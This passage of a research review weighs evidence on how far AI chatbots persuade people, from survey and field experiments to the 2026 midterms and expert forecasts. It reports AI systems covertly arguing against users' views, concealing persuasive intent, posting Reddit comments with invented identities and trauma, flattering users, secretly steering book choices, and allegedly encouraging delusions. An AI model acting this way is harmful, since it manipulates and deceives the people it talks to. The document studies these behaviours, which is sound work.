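| Lin and colleagues | Preference between candidates, 0–100 | Chatbot for the other candidate | US 2.9, Canada 10.0, Poland 9.9 points | About a third left after one month (US) |
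| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | Neutral conversation | AI about 13, debaters 8.3, ordinary people 4.7 points | After 5–10 months: AI 1.9, all human persuaders 0.4 points |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Gift from a £1 bonus | Neutral conversation | AI 21.3p, canvassers 6.6p | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Chen and colleagues | Share taking the chatbot's side | Unrelated video or blank page | Immigration 20.3, minimum wage 13.6 percentage points | Not measured |
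| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory, 0–100 | Same person's earlier belief | 13.6 points up or 12.1 down | Not measured: researchers corrected the false claims at once |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Share signing a petition | Neutral conversation | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | Not measured |

### What paid attention does to the results

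Nearly all the participants in these experiments came from websites that pay people to take part in research. The British studies of human experts and of petitions paid about £12 an hour. Payment attracts people who would never have started a political conversation with a chatbot, and gives them a reason to read long messages on topics such as voting systems. Participants also hear from only one side during the session, whereas a voter at home can close the window, ask a friend or see an opposing advertisement a minute later.

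Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers paid the control group as well. Comparing the groups correctly measures how a conversation affects people who have one, but it doesn't measure exposure, meaning how many people would have one without being paid. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one person in fifty in the target population would take part, the average opinion in that population would move by 0.2 points. An expert who applies the 10-point figure to the whole public overestimates the effect fiftyfold, even if they don't think anyone is gullible.

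It is less clear whether the experiments also overstate the effect on people who would choose to talk with a chatbot. These people might pay less attention than paid participants, but they might also trust AI more, and Costello and colleagues found that trusting people are easier to persuade. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them wary. A user who asks a chatbot for neutral advice gets no such warning.

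The people in the 2025 British experiments kept talking for longer than they needed to earn their fee, which suggests some real interest. But they had already sat down to do a paid survey, so this is weak evidence about what they would do in their free time. AISI and the researchers say they don't know whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled discussions.

Some of the immediate change in opinion in paid experiments may come from participants giving the answers they think the researchers want, a common objection to such studies. But this does not easily explain a real signature given with an email address, or a difference in opinion ten months later.

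### From points to people

When average opinion shifts by 10 points, the number of people who change sides depends on where they started. If everyone starts at 45 and moves up 10 points, the whole group goes from mild opposition to mild support, but a group that starts at 20 would still be opposed at 30.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked at participants who had opposed the position their persuader was defending. After talking with the AI, 48% of them supported that position, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of people. The AI didn't cause all of that 48%, because some participants would have given a different answer the second time anyway, and the researchers don't say how many opponents in the control group did so. The difference between AI and human persuaders, 16.5 percentage points, is a safer figure. It is far larger than the AI's lead in average opinion,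 which ranged from about 4 to 8 points, probably because many of these opponents had started close to the middle.

Chen and colleagues already report their results as shares of people, but they count a move from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement as a gain. A campaign would value that change, but it is much smaller than turning a committed opponent into a supporter, which is what many people imagine when they hear that AI changed someone's mind.

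Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada, the share choosing Mark Carney differed by 8.4 percentage points depending on which chatbot people talked to, and the share choosing Pierre Poilievre differed by 9.8 points. Both were close to the 10.0-point difference on the preference scale. In Poland, the scale showed a difference of 9.9 points, but the share choosing Karol Nawrocki in the first round differed by only 6.3. Because the two measures can differ, a forecaster estimating the effect on votes should look for a study that asked about vote choice. Even those answers were given minutes after the conversation and may not match how people later voted.

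## Field experiments and evidence from real use

The experiments described so far show what happens once someone is in a persuasive conversation, but most people open a chatbot for help with something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change its users' opinions under those conditions and found that it hardly changed them.

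### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the study comparing chatbots with campaign advertisements, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered eight-week experiment. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

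Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The effect of the overt conversation shows that people's views on this policy could be changed, so stubbornness doesn't explain why the covert chatbot had so little effect.

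The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, a simple comparison of two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so the true effect could lie between about −0.05 and 0.12. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would narrow this range. Even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the overt conversation.

The meaning of the small average effect depends on how often the policy came up. If it came up for only one user in ten, and the covert arguments moved those users as far as the overt conversation moved the third group, the average would be close to what Kalla found. If it came up for nearly everyone, the covert arguments must have been weak. The first possibility is more worrying, because a chatbot that rarely discusses a tax might discuss a war or an epidemic with most of its users.

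The chatbot also had to wait for a chance to make its argument, but a company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could make it raise the subject or slant its answers on related subjects. Kalla's chatbot always argued against the user's own view, whereas a political actor might prefer to encourage existing supporters to vote. The overt conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effect of covert arguments made weeks earlier.

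Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into overtly persuasive conversations. This is a good reason not to apply their results to everyone who uses a chatbot, but it is less relevant to a campaign that contacts voters itself.

An expert who expected ordinary chatbot use to shift opinion by 20 points would have been badly wrong about this experiment. The expert might still have been right about how easily people are persuaded, since the third group did shift by about that much. The mistake would have been about exposure, so it may not have come from the third-person effect.

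### Influence without an argument

Using a chatbot can change people in ways that a question about policy would miss. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Stanford-led experiment in which regular users gave up AI assistants for two weeks. They felt less lonely and spent time with more people in person, even though most had used AI mainly for everyday work tasks. Participants knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced how they described their feelings.

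In another trial, participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. They assigned some participants to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT and others to discuss non-personal ones. The main result is the paper's title, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026).

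Neither study involved a chatbot with a political message. An expert who says AI will greatly influence people may be thinking of changes like these, and Kalla's result would not show that the expert is wrong.

### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Campaigns can contact voters directly instead of waiting for a topic to come up. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of American campaigns used chatbots to text with voters before the November midterms. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

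Few voters seem to have wanted to talk to one campaign's chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites the campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. About two or three of every thousand targeted voters therefore stayed engaged that long.

This response rate comes from a single campaign, and it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The voters who replied may have already supported the candidate. The rate also doesn't show that AI put people off, since we would need to know how many reply when a volunteer sends the text. The minority who stayed for an hour are notable because conversations in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted about nine minutes, although an hour of texting may include long pauses.

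A second figure also suggests that few people want to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to do so. The figure is second-hand and comes with little detail about how the invitation was worded, so it is only a rough indication.

Contacting voters with AI may also lose a campaign some goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research measures attitude change in people who have no choice about seeing the message, not whether they consider such outreach legitimate. In an experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom, they report one penalty for outreach that tries to persuade and another for outreach that uses AI. A campaign could therefore win over some of the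 people who reply while annoying some of the far larger number who don't.

Advertising was a much bigger expense. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, that Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, and that the campaigns acknowledged the advertisements were not very effective. But an AI-generated advertisement is still a static message, and its main benefit to the campaign may be that it is cheaper to make, so its failure would be weak evidence about chatbots.

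### What the election results can show

Tadepalli also uses the midterm results as evidence. If AI messages had changed many minds, he reasons, voters should have swung late towards the side that sent most of them, and polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, so they should have done better than their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

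This reasoning cannot isolate the effect of AI. Polls can be wrong because pollsters reach too few of one party's supporters or misjudge who will vote. Republicans might have done slightly worse without the AI advertisements. If the advertisements won them half a point in the last days of the campaign, the polls would have been wrong by four and a half points without AI rather than by four, and nobody could have detected the advertisements' effect from the results.

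Timing is another problem, because advertisements that changed minds in September would have changed answers to polls in October. The polls could therefore have been accurate however persuasive the advertisements were. Only persuasion that happened after the last polls would show up as polling error.

The two parties also used AI differently. Parsi's chatbots worked for a Democrat, and voters of both parties could ask a chatbot for advice without any campaign's involvement, so total spending on AI advertisements does not show which party gained more from AI overall.

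The midterm results are almost no evidence for or against effects of the size that advertisements usually have. They count against a very large effect. If AI advertisements had won Republicans ten points at the last moment, the polls would have been wrong by 14 points without them, which is hard to believe. But nobody who had read the research on political advertising would have expected an effect that large.

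A campaign could learn much more by texting a random half of its list. American voting records are public and show who voted, but not for whom, so the campaign could measure the effect on turnout directly and survey both halves about which candidate they chose. With a response rate of 1.7%, it would need a very long list.

### Influence operations

Governments that want to interfere abroad have fewer scruples than most campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads to real audiences. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

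These operations failed to get an audience, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive their posts would have been to readers. The operations in the first report also predate the models that beat champion debaters. OpenAI can only observe the use of its own products, so an operator who runs an open model on private computers would not appear in its reports.

Tadepalli describes a case from his own experience in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the American company Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that an anonymous account making such an argument has ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but someone who became slightly more sympathetic to chip exports after reading fifty of these posts might not notice the change, just as Douglas and Sutton's participants did not notice theirs.

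### The Reddit experiment

Researchers ran one covert operation that did reach real people in a political discussion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, an anonymous team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), presents this as a large-scale field experiment prompted by warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

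*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. It reports that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model compared them in a tournament, and the winner appeared on the forum after a random delay. In one condition, the models received only the post. In another, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had made from the poster's earlier posts. A third condition used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had previously persuaded people on the forum.

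The outcome measure was the "delta", which forum users award to a comment that has changed their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so the comments persuaded some people by the forum's standard.

The result is hard to apply elsewhere because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and promised to consider them, which makes them more receptive than most online audiences. They also award deltas in public, and a delta doesn't show how far a person's view moved or whether the change lasted a week. The released data do not identify which model or condition produced each comment, so outsiders cannot use them to tell whether the personal information made any difference.

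The comments were also often dishonest. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% claimed an identity for their supposed author, and 65% appealed to personal experience that no language model could have had. Some accounts claimed professional authority or invoked personal trauma. If the comments did persuade people, part of the effect may have come from these invented people rather than the arguments, and a human could have invented them too, though more slowly.

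Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part or to have a model guess their ethnicity. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished posting, and the moderators told the users in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken down. Other researchers are therefore unlikely to repeat the experiment, and the full results have not had the scrutiny that publication would have brought.

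The episode is better evidence about detection than about persuasion. More than thirty automated accounts argued with people for four months on a closely moderated forum, and the moderators didn't know until the researchers told them.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Several researchers think these cases have a common explanation. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that generative AI would not greatly increase the influence of misinformation, because supply had never limited that influence. The internet already holds more misinformation than anyone could read, and producing more, or producing it more cheaply, does not give people more time to read it. Most people see little of it, and the few who want it can already find plenty.

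Simon made a similar case about persuasion in 2026, after chatbots had become much better at it. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting someone's attention. He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching voters, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing, so if words were the main expense, AI would have cut the total by far more than a quarter to a half.

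*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing patterns of exposure more than it changes them. It also predicts that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news, and that changing public opinion durably and on a large scale will remain difficult.

Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and that people who volunteer probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The second claim is doubtful because people join these studies to earn money, often before they know the topic, and those with strong beliefs may have as much reason to join as anyone else.

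The argument is about exposure, so it doesn't support the idea that people are hard to persuade once they are listening. If anything, an AI may have an advantage at that stage. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more as a result. Many thought that an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

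Those topics were trivial, and people might argue harder about abortion. But the studies suggest that an AI can be bad at getting people's attention and still be good at persuading them once it has it.

### Campaigns that nobody detects

The failed influence operations are the ones that somebody caught. Clumsy operations are easier to catch than skilful ones, so the reports may miss the best operators. The Reddit experiment shows that this concern is realistic.

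Concealment also seems to make a chatbot more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that presented itself as outreach from a campaign for a policy. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent cut its effect from 12.6 points to 6.3. The most detailed disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal. A covert campaign would not reveal this, so an estimate based on openly persuasive chatbots could be too low for covert ones.

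In the writing experiments described earlier, by contrast, warning people that the assistant was biased did not reduce its influence. People may find it easier to discount a campaigner's arguments than sentences already in their own essay.

A secret campaign can hide its origin, but if it reaches millions of people, someone can see the posts. The argument about undetected campaigns is therefore more convincing for small targets, such as the members of one committee or the voters in one town, than for a whole country. A lack of evidence also can't count as a sign of skilful concealment, because then no observation could lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

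### People who ask a chatbot for advice

People who start a conversation with a chatbot are already paying attention to it. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans turned to AI for information about the midterms, and that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. That is roughly one adult in five, although most of their searches presumably have nothing to do with politics.

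*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested how far a chatbot can steer people who want help choosing a book. Participants picked from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly designated as sponsored. When a chatbot steered people towards the sponsored books and concealed that it was doing so, they chose one 40.7% of the time, compared with 22.4% for people who used an ordinary search engine. The participants already wanted a recommendation, so the chatbot didn't have to attract their attention.

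Choosing a free book matters much less than choosing a president, and most people have stronger views about presidents. But a voter choosing among unfamiliar candidates for a county office may be in a similar position to someone browsing a catalogue. Such voters know little, want an answer, and may ask the chatbot minutes before they fill in the ballot, leaving no time for the effect to fade before they vote.

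Kalla's experiment partly addresses this concern, since the covert chatbot also waited for people to bring the subject up. But it did not test people who were about to vote and asked the chatbot whom to choose. For them, the relevant actor would be the company that makes the chatbot, or anyone who can influence what it reads. A threat model about foreign propagandists would omit both.

### Close elections

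An effect too small to notice can still decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, so the covert chatbot's estimated effect of 1 percentage point would have been enough to change the winner.

That estimate is for an economic policy, though, and opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change. A chatbot would also have to push all its users in the same direction, whereas Kalla's argued against whatever each user believed. Rival campaigns with similar tools may also partly cancel each other out.

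In a race that close, many things could have changed the result, including the weather or the ballot design. Someone who says AI could swing an election and someone who says AI barely changes anyone's mind may therefore agree about the size of the effect but disagree about how much a small effect matters. Neither has to think voters are gullible. If AI did decide such an election, nobody could prove it from the result, for the same reasons nobody can tell from the midterms whether AI advertising worked.

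### Serious harm to a few people

An average near zero can also hide severe harm to a small number of users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press in October 2026, reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

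No court has yet tested these allegations. Lawyers also choose cases because the harm was terrible, so we can't tell from the complaints how common such harm is. But we also can't tell from the experiments that it is rare enough to ignore. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, an experiment with 3,160 participants would most likely include no one who was harmed, even though 10,000 people would be harmed among 100 million users.

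Researchers cannot simply experiment on the people most at risk. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that experiments with people face ethical obstacles when the topic is harmful. It also argues that a persuasion attempt that seems to fail in testing may still create doubt or influence a vulnerable audience the testers never considered. For the most serious crimes, even a very low success rate would matter.

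The harm alleged in the lawsuits also differs from what the political experiments measure. Some of the alleged conduct consists of going along with what a user already believed, and no campaign was trying to convince these users of anything. The conversations may also have lasted for months. A forecaster who multiplied a nine-minute persuasion effect by the number of users would not be estimating this harm.

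The risk of this kind of harm is concentrated in a minority of people, so most people who think others are more susceptible than themselves will be right. An official would be wrong to dismiss the concern as another case of the third-person effect. A heavy user who is sure that only other people are vulnerable might also be wrong.

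## Tests of predicted persuasion against measured results

Most surveys of experts ask how worried they are, and no experiment can show that a level of worry is wrong. A few research teams have instead asked people to predict how much particular messages would change opinions or behavior, then compared the predictions with the measured effects. People overestimated the effects in most of these studies but underestimated some, and specialists were often little better than anyone else at telling strong messages from weak ones.

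### Campaign professionals and the public

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test with political messages, reported in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 messages that campaigners had used for or against 21 proposals, such as legalizing marijuana or cancelling student debt. They then ran a survey experiment with 23,167 people, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Some participants read messages on three issues, and a control group read none.

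The researchers also asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages would work. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations, and 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners with long experience or special knowledge of an issue did no better than the rest. Stafford adds in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the practitioners did not agree with one another, so they weren't all following the same mistaken theory.

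The public predicted larger average persuasive effects than the practitioners did, and larger than the experiment found. Once Broockman and colleagues accounted for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage.

A forecaster can misjudge the average effect of a set of messages, their ranking, or both. Suppose three messages actually move opinion by 1, 3 and 5 points. A forecaster who predicts 11, 13 and 15 ranks them correctly but overestimates the average by 10 points, while one who predicts 5, 3 and 1 gets the average right but reverses the ranking. A campaign manager choosing a leaflet needs the ranking, while an official estimating the danger to the public mostly needs the average.

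The public's inflated expectations matter more for a risk estimate than the poor ranking that made the headlines. They are also the clearest case so far of people overestimating how easily others are persuaded, whereas Douglas and Sutton's students judged their classmates about right. But inflated expectations alone do not show that the third-person effect caused them.

The predicted ranking may also have been more accurate than it looks. The experiment produced 67,215 answers, fewer than 400 per message even counting the control group. With so few answers per message, chance alone will put some messages in the wrong order, so even a forecaster who knew the true order would get part of the measured order wrong. Chance affects the average much less, because the average combines all the messages.

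Marketers seem to have similar trouble ranking advertisements. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found no significant correlation between the budgets that expert marketers at a Fortune 500 company gave advertisements and how those advertisements performed. This is weaker evidence, since a company may spend heavily on an advertisement for reasons other than expecting it to persuade.

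### Where expertise helps

Other studies also suggest that expertise helps people predict the average size of effects more than it helps them rank those effects. Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, asked 1,034 people to predict the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. An experiment with 4,931 Republicans and Democrats had found no evidence that any of the seven worked better than a baseline message. Laypeople, academics and behavioral science practitioners all overestimated the messages' effects, but the academics and practitioners made smaller errors. This may be only because they knew that short messages like these usually do little.

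Participants' average predictions for the 56 effects were uncorrelated with the results (r = −.03). This is weak evidence about their forecasting skill, because the messages all had effects near zero, so there was no real ranking to predict.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 100 projects from a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies' results. The site had received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for a study predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy. Confident forecasters were less accurate than hesitant ones.

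Averaging many forecasts can make a ranking much more accurate. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report how well 119 researchers predicted 24 effects in an experiment on how people react to angry men and women at work. Their average forecasts correlated with the results at .87, compared with .67 for the median individual. The researchers still overestimated how much gender bias the experiment would find. Campaign messages on one proposal are harder to rank because they are all meant to do the same thing, whereas these effects concerned six different qualities, such as warmth and competence, which anger changes to different degrees.

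The accuracy of forecasts may also depend on the kind of expert. In *academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions*, academics recognized more of the interventions that failed, and practitioners more of those that worked. A panel of only academics might therefore miss a persuasive technique that a campaign consultant would spot, while a panel of only consultants might flag more techniques that don't work.

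*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares forecasts by 237 behavioral scientists with a model that predicted zero effect for every trial. The trials were run by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, forms and reminders. The paper concludes that simple models do at least as well as the scientists. But a forecast of zero would have been far off for the experiments with AI conversations, where the typical effect on policy opinions was 9 to 13 points, so overestimates of weak nudges are poor evidence that people overestimate how persuasive chatbots are.

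### Phone calls from politicians

*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues, 2023) shows how experts handle exposure and unwelcome evidence. In it, 280 academics, students and policy researchers forecast the results of a field experiment in Pakistan. Members of a provincial assembly had recorded phone messages for their constituents, sometimes with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. Some households later received a second call that responded to the answers.

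The forecasters expected the calls to improve constituents' views of the politician and the government, and to make constituents more willing to hold politicians to account. Their average predictions ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations across outcomes, while the measured effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. Ahrenshop and colleagues note that the forecasts were often more than five times too large, but a ratio means little when the true effect is nearly zero. No average forecast missed by more than 0.12 standard deviations, or 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25.

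The forecasters were much less accurate about how many people would take part. They expected 49% of households to answer the phone, but 73% did. They expected 51% of those who answered to respond to the question, but only 24% did. Multiplied together, their predictions imply that 25% of households would answer and respond, compared with the actual 17%.

The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of forecasters to estimate participation before estimating the effects. This should have lowered their forecasts by reminding them that few people would respond, but it made no significant difference. Apparently the experts did not estimate the average effect by combining how many people would take part with how much each would be affected. Someone who skips this step when estimating AI persuasion will treat a result from paid participants as a forecast for the whole country.

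Before estimating participation, some forecasters also learned that an earlier pilot of the calls had found no significant effects. Among people unfamiliar with this area of research, those who knew about the pilot predicted a response rate 16 percentage points lower than those who did not. Knowing about it made no difference among people who called themselves familiar with the research. They may have been stubborn, or they may have reasonably assumed that nobody repeats a failed pilot without improving it first. The group that saw the pilot's results had also answered other questions beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

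### Persuasion that people like or dislike

The third-person effect is largest for undesirable messages, which suggests that people might overestimate persuasion they dislike and underestimate persuasion they favor. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, come close to testing this. They recruited 795 American climate advocates, moderates and sceptics to predict how 60 news articles about climate change would affect readers in each group. They then randomly assigned about a thousand sceptics to read either one of these articles or an article on another subject.

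Advocates expected the articles to have no effect on sceptics, while sceptics expected them to make other sceptics more opposed. Both groups were wrong about belief, since reading an article raised belief in the seriousness of climate change by 0.23 standard deviations. The advocates were roughly right about the other outcomes, as reading an article had no detectable effect on average support for climate policies, intended behavior or donations. Neither group could tell the stronger articles from the weaker ones. The 35 articles that both groups expected to backfire worked about as well as the 21 that advocates expected to succeed.

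The sceptics predicted a backlash of 0.52 standard deviations, but these are standard deviations of the forecasters' answers on a scale from −10 to +10. The measured effect is in standard deviations of readers' attitudes, so we can compare the direction of the two effects but not their size.

The predictions about moderate readers are more informative. If people overrate persuasion they dislike, sceptics should have expected the largest effect on moderates. Instead, they predicted the smallest effect, 0.35, while advocates predicted 0.94. The study did not measure the real effect on moderates, so the advocates may have greatly overestimated it. These results look more like the false consensus seen with election polls than the third-person effect.

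The table compares this study with the others that measured an average effect. The forecasters' view of each message is a guess, except in the climate study.

| Message | Forecasters | Their view of its aim | Forecast compared with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate articles, read by sceptics | Climate advocates | Favorable | Too low for belief |
| Climate articles, read by sceptics | Climate sceptics | Unfavorable | Too low, and in the wrong direction |
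| Messages encouraging masks | Academics, practitioners and laypeople | Mostly favorable | Too high |
| Phone calls from politicians | Academics and policy researchers | Mostly favorable | Too high |
| Campaign messages for and against proposals | The public | Mixed | Too high |

People underestimated the effects of messages they disliked and overestimated the effects of messages they probably approved of, the opposite of what the third-person effect predicts. The audience's reputation for stubbornness fits these errors better. Forecasters underestimated the effects of articles aimed at climate sceptics. In the mask study, they expected smaller effects on Republicans than on Democrats, and clearly overestimated only the effects on Democrats. If the same is true of AI, people may overestimate its influence on ordinary voters and underestimate its influence on committed partisans.

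Dislike of masks could still have affected predictions in the mask study, since more conservative forecasters made larger errors and conservatives were generally less keen on masks. But Dimant and colleagues squared the errors for this analysis, so the result doesn't show whether the conservatives' predictions were too high or too low.

A climate sceptic who thinks an article is mistaken may expect others to see through it, whereas someone who fears a propaganda chatbot thinks it is deceptive and may expect it to fool others. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of forecasters the same AI conversation, telling one group that a health agency was responsible and the other that a foreign government was. If the second group predicted a larger effect, that would show the source had influenced its forecast. Comparing both forecasts with the measured effect would show which group was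 closer.

### Forecasts of AI's influence

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked experts to predict how conversations with an AI would influence people. They studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, such as how much money to give to another person or how to invest. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked with a chatbot for about three minutes or had no conversation before deciding.

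Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields whether the conversations would push people with opposite leanings further apart, and 82.3% predicted that they would. The conversations instead brought people closer together, by 0.13 standard deviations on the measure that matched the forecast question. Only one in ten researchers had predicted convergence that large. A similar share of senior researchers and of computer scientists expected people to move apart.

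The experts predicted the chatbot's behavior better than its effect on users. Nearly 85% correctly predicted that it would be sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's own leaning. The other 38% seem to have given people enough new information to reconsider. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, so that 77% of its considerations favored the user's leaning, people's views ended up about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. So sycophancy did push people apart, as the experts feared, but the information that came with it had at least as much influence in the other direction.

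The chatbot did change people's decisions, so an expert who expected it to have no influence would also have been wrong. The forecasters were mostly researchers who study people or how people use computers. They weren't predicting what months of flattery would do to a lonely or delusional user, which is closer to the harm alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI. A three-minute conversation about an investment provides little evidence about that danger.

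People can also overestimate AI's effects without thinking that anyone is gullible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a trial in which participants attempted core laboratory tasks in biology. The median forecaster expected 12% of participants with only the internet to succeed, and 7% did. The median forecast for participants with language models was 27%, and 5% succeeded. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, forecast the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology.

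The forecasters overrated either the models or people's ability to use them. A similar error could inflate an estimate of AI persuasion.

Forecasts made before the best-known experiments on AI persuasion are hard to find, including for those on conspiracy beliefs, personalised messages and contests between AI and human persuaders. Nobody appears to have compared AI safety researchers' forecasts of persuasion effects with measured results. Without that comparison, critics who say these researchers overrate AI persuasion are extrapolating from other people's mistakes about other kinds of messages, and defenders of the researchers' judgment have no track record to cite.

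### Scoring public predictions

Some public predictions about AI persuasion can be compared with later evidence. In a post on October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion "well before" it surpassed them in general intelligence, and added that the results might be "very strange outcomes". His post includes claims about ability, timing and consequences. Tadepalli quotes it as a sign of how seriously the industry takes the danger.

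Altman was right about ability, at least for text conversations between strangers. Most studies over the next two years found AI and people about equally persuasive, but by June 2026, AI had beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in their first two studies, and none did better than the AI. The best moved opinion by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which would make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary, but a version without this adjustment found no convincing exceptions either. The researchers warn that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

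The claim about timing can't be scored because there is no agreed test for when AI becomes superhuman at general intelligence, and "well before" could mean one year or ten.

The claim about consequences is so vague that almost nothing could prove it wrong. If "very strange outcomes" meant that AI would persuade large numbers of voters to change sides, the evidence so far does not show this. Eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly moved people's views, and few voters replied to one campaign's chatbot in the 2026 midterms. If Altman meant that some people would form delusions after long conversations, the lawsuits may eventually provide evidence. Altman did not say how many people AI would reach, so readers who took the post as a forecast about elections had to assume the scale.

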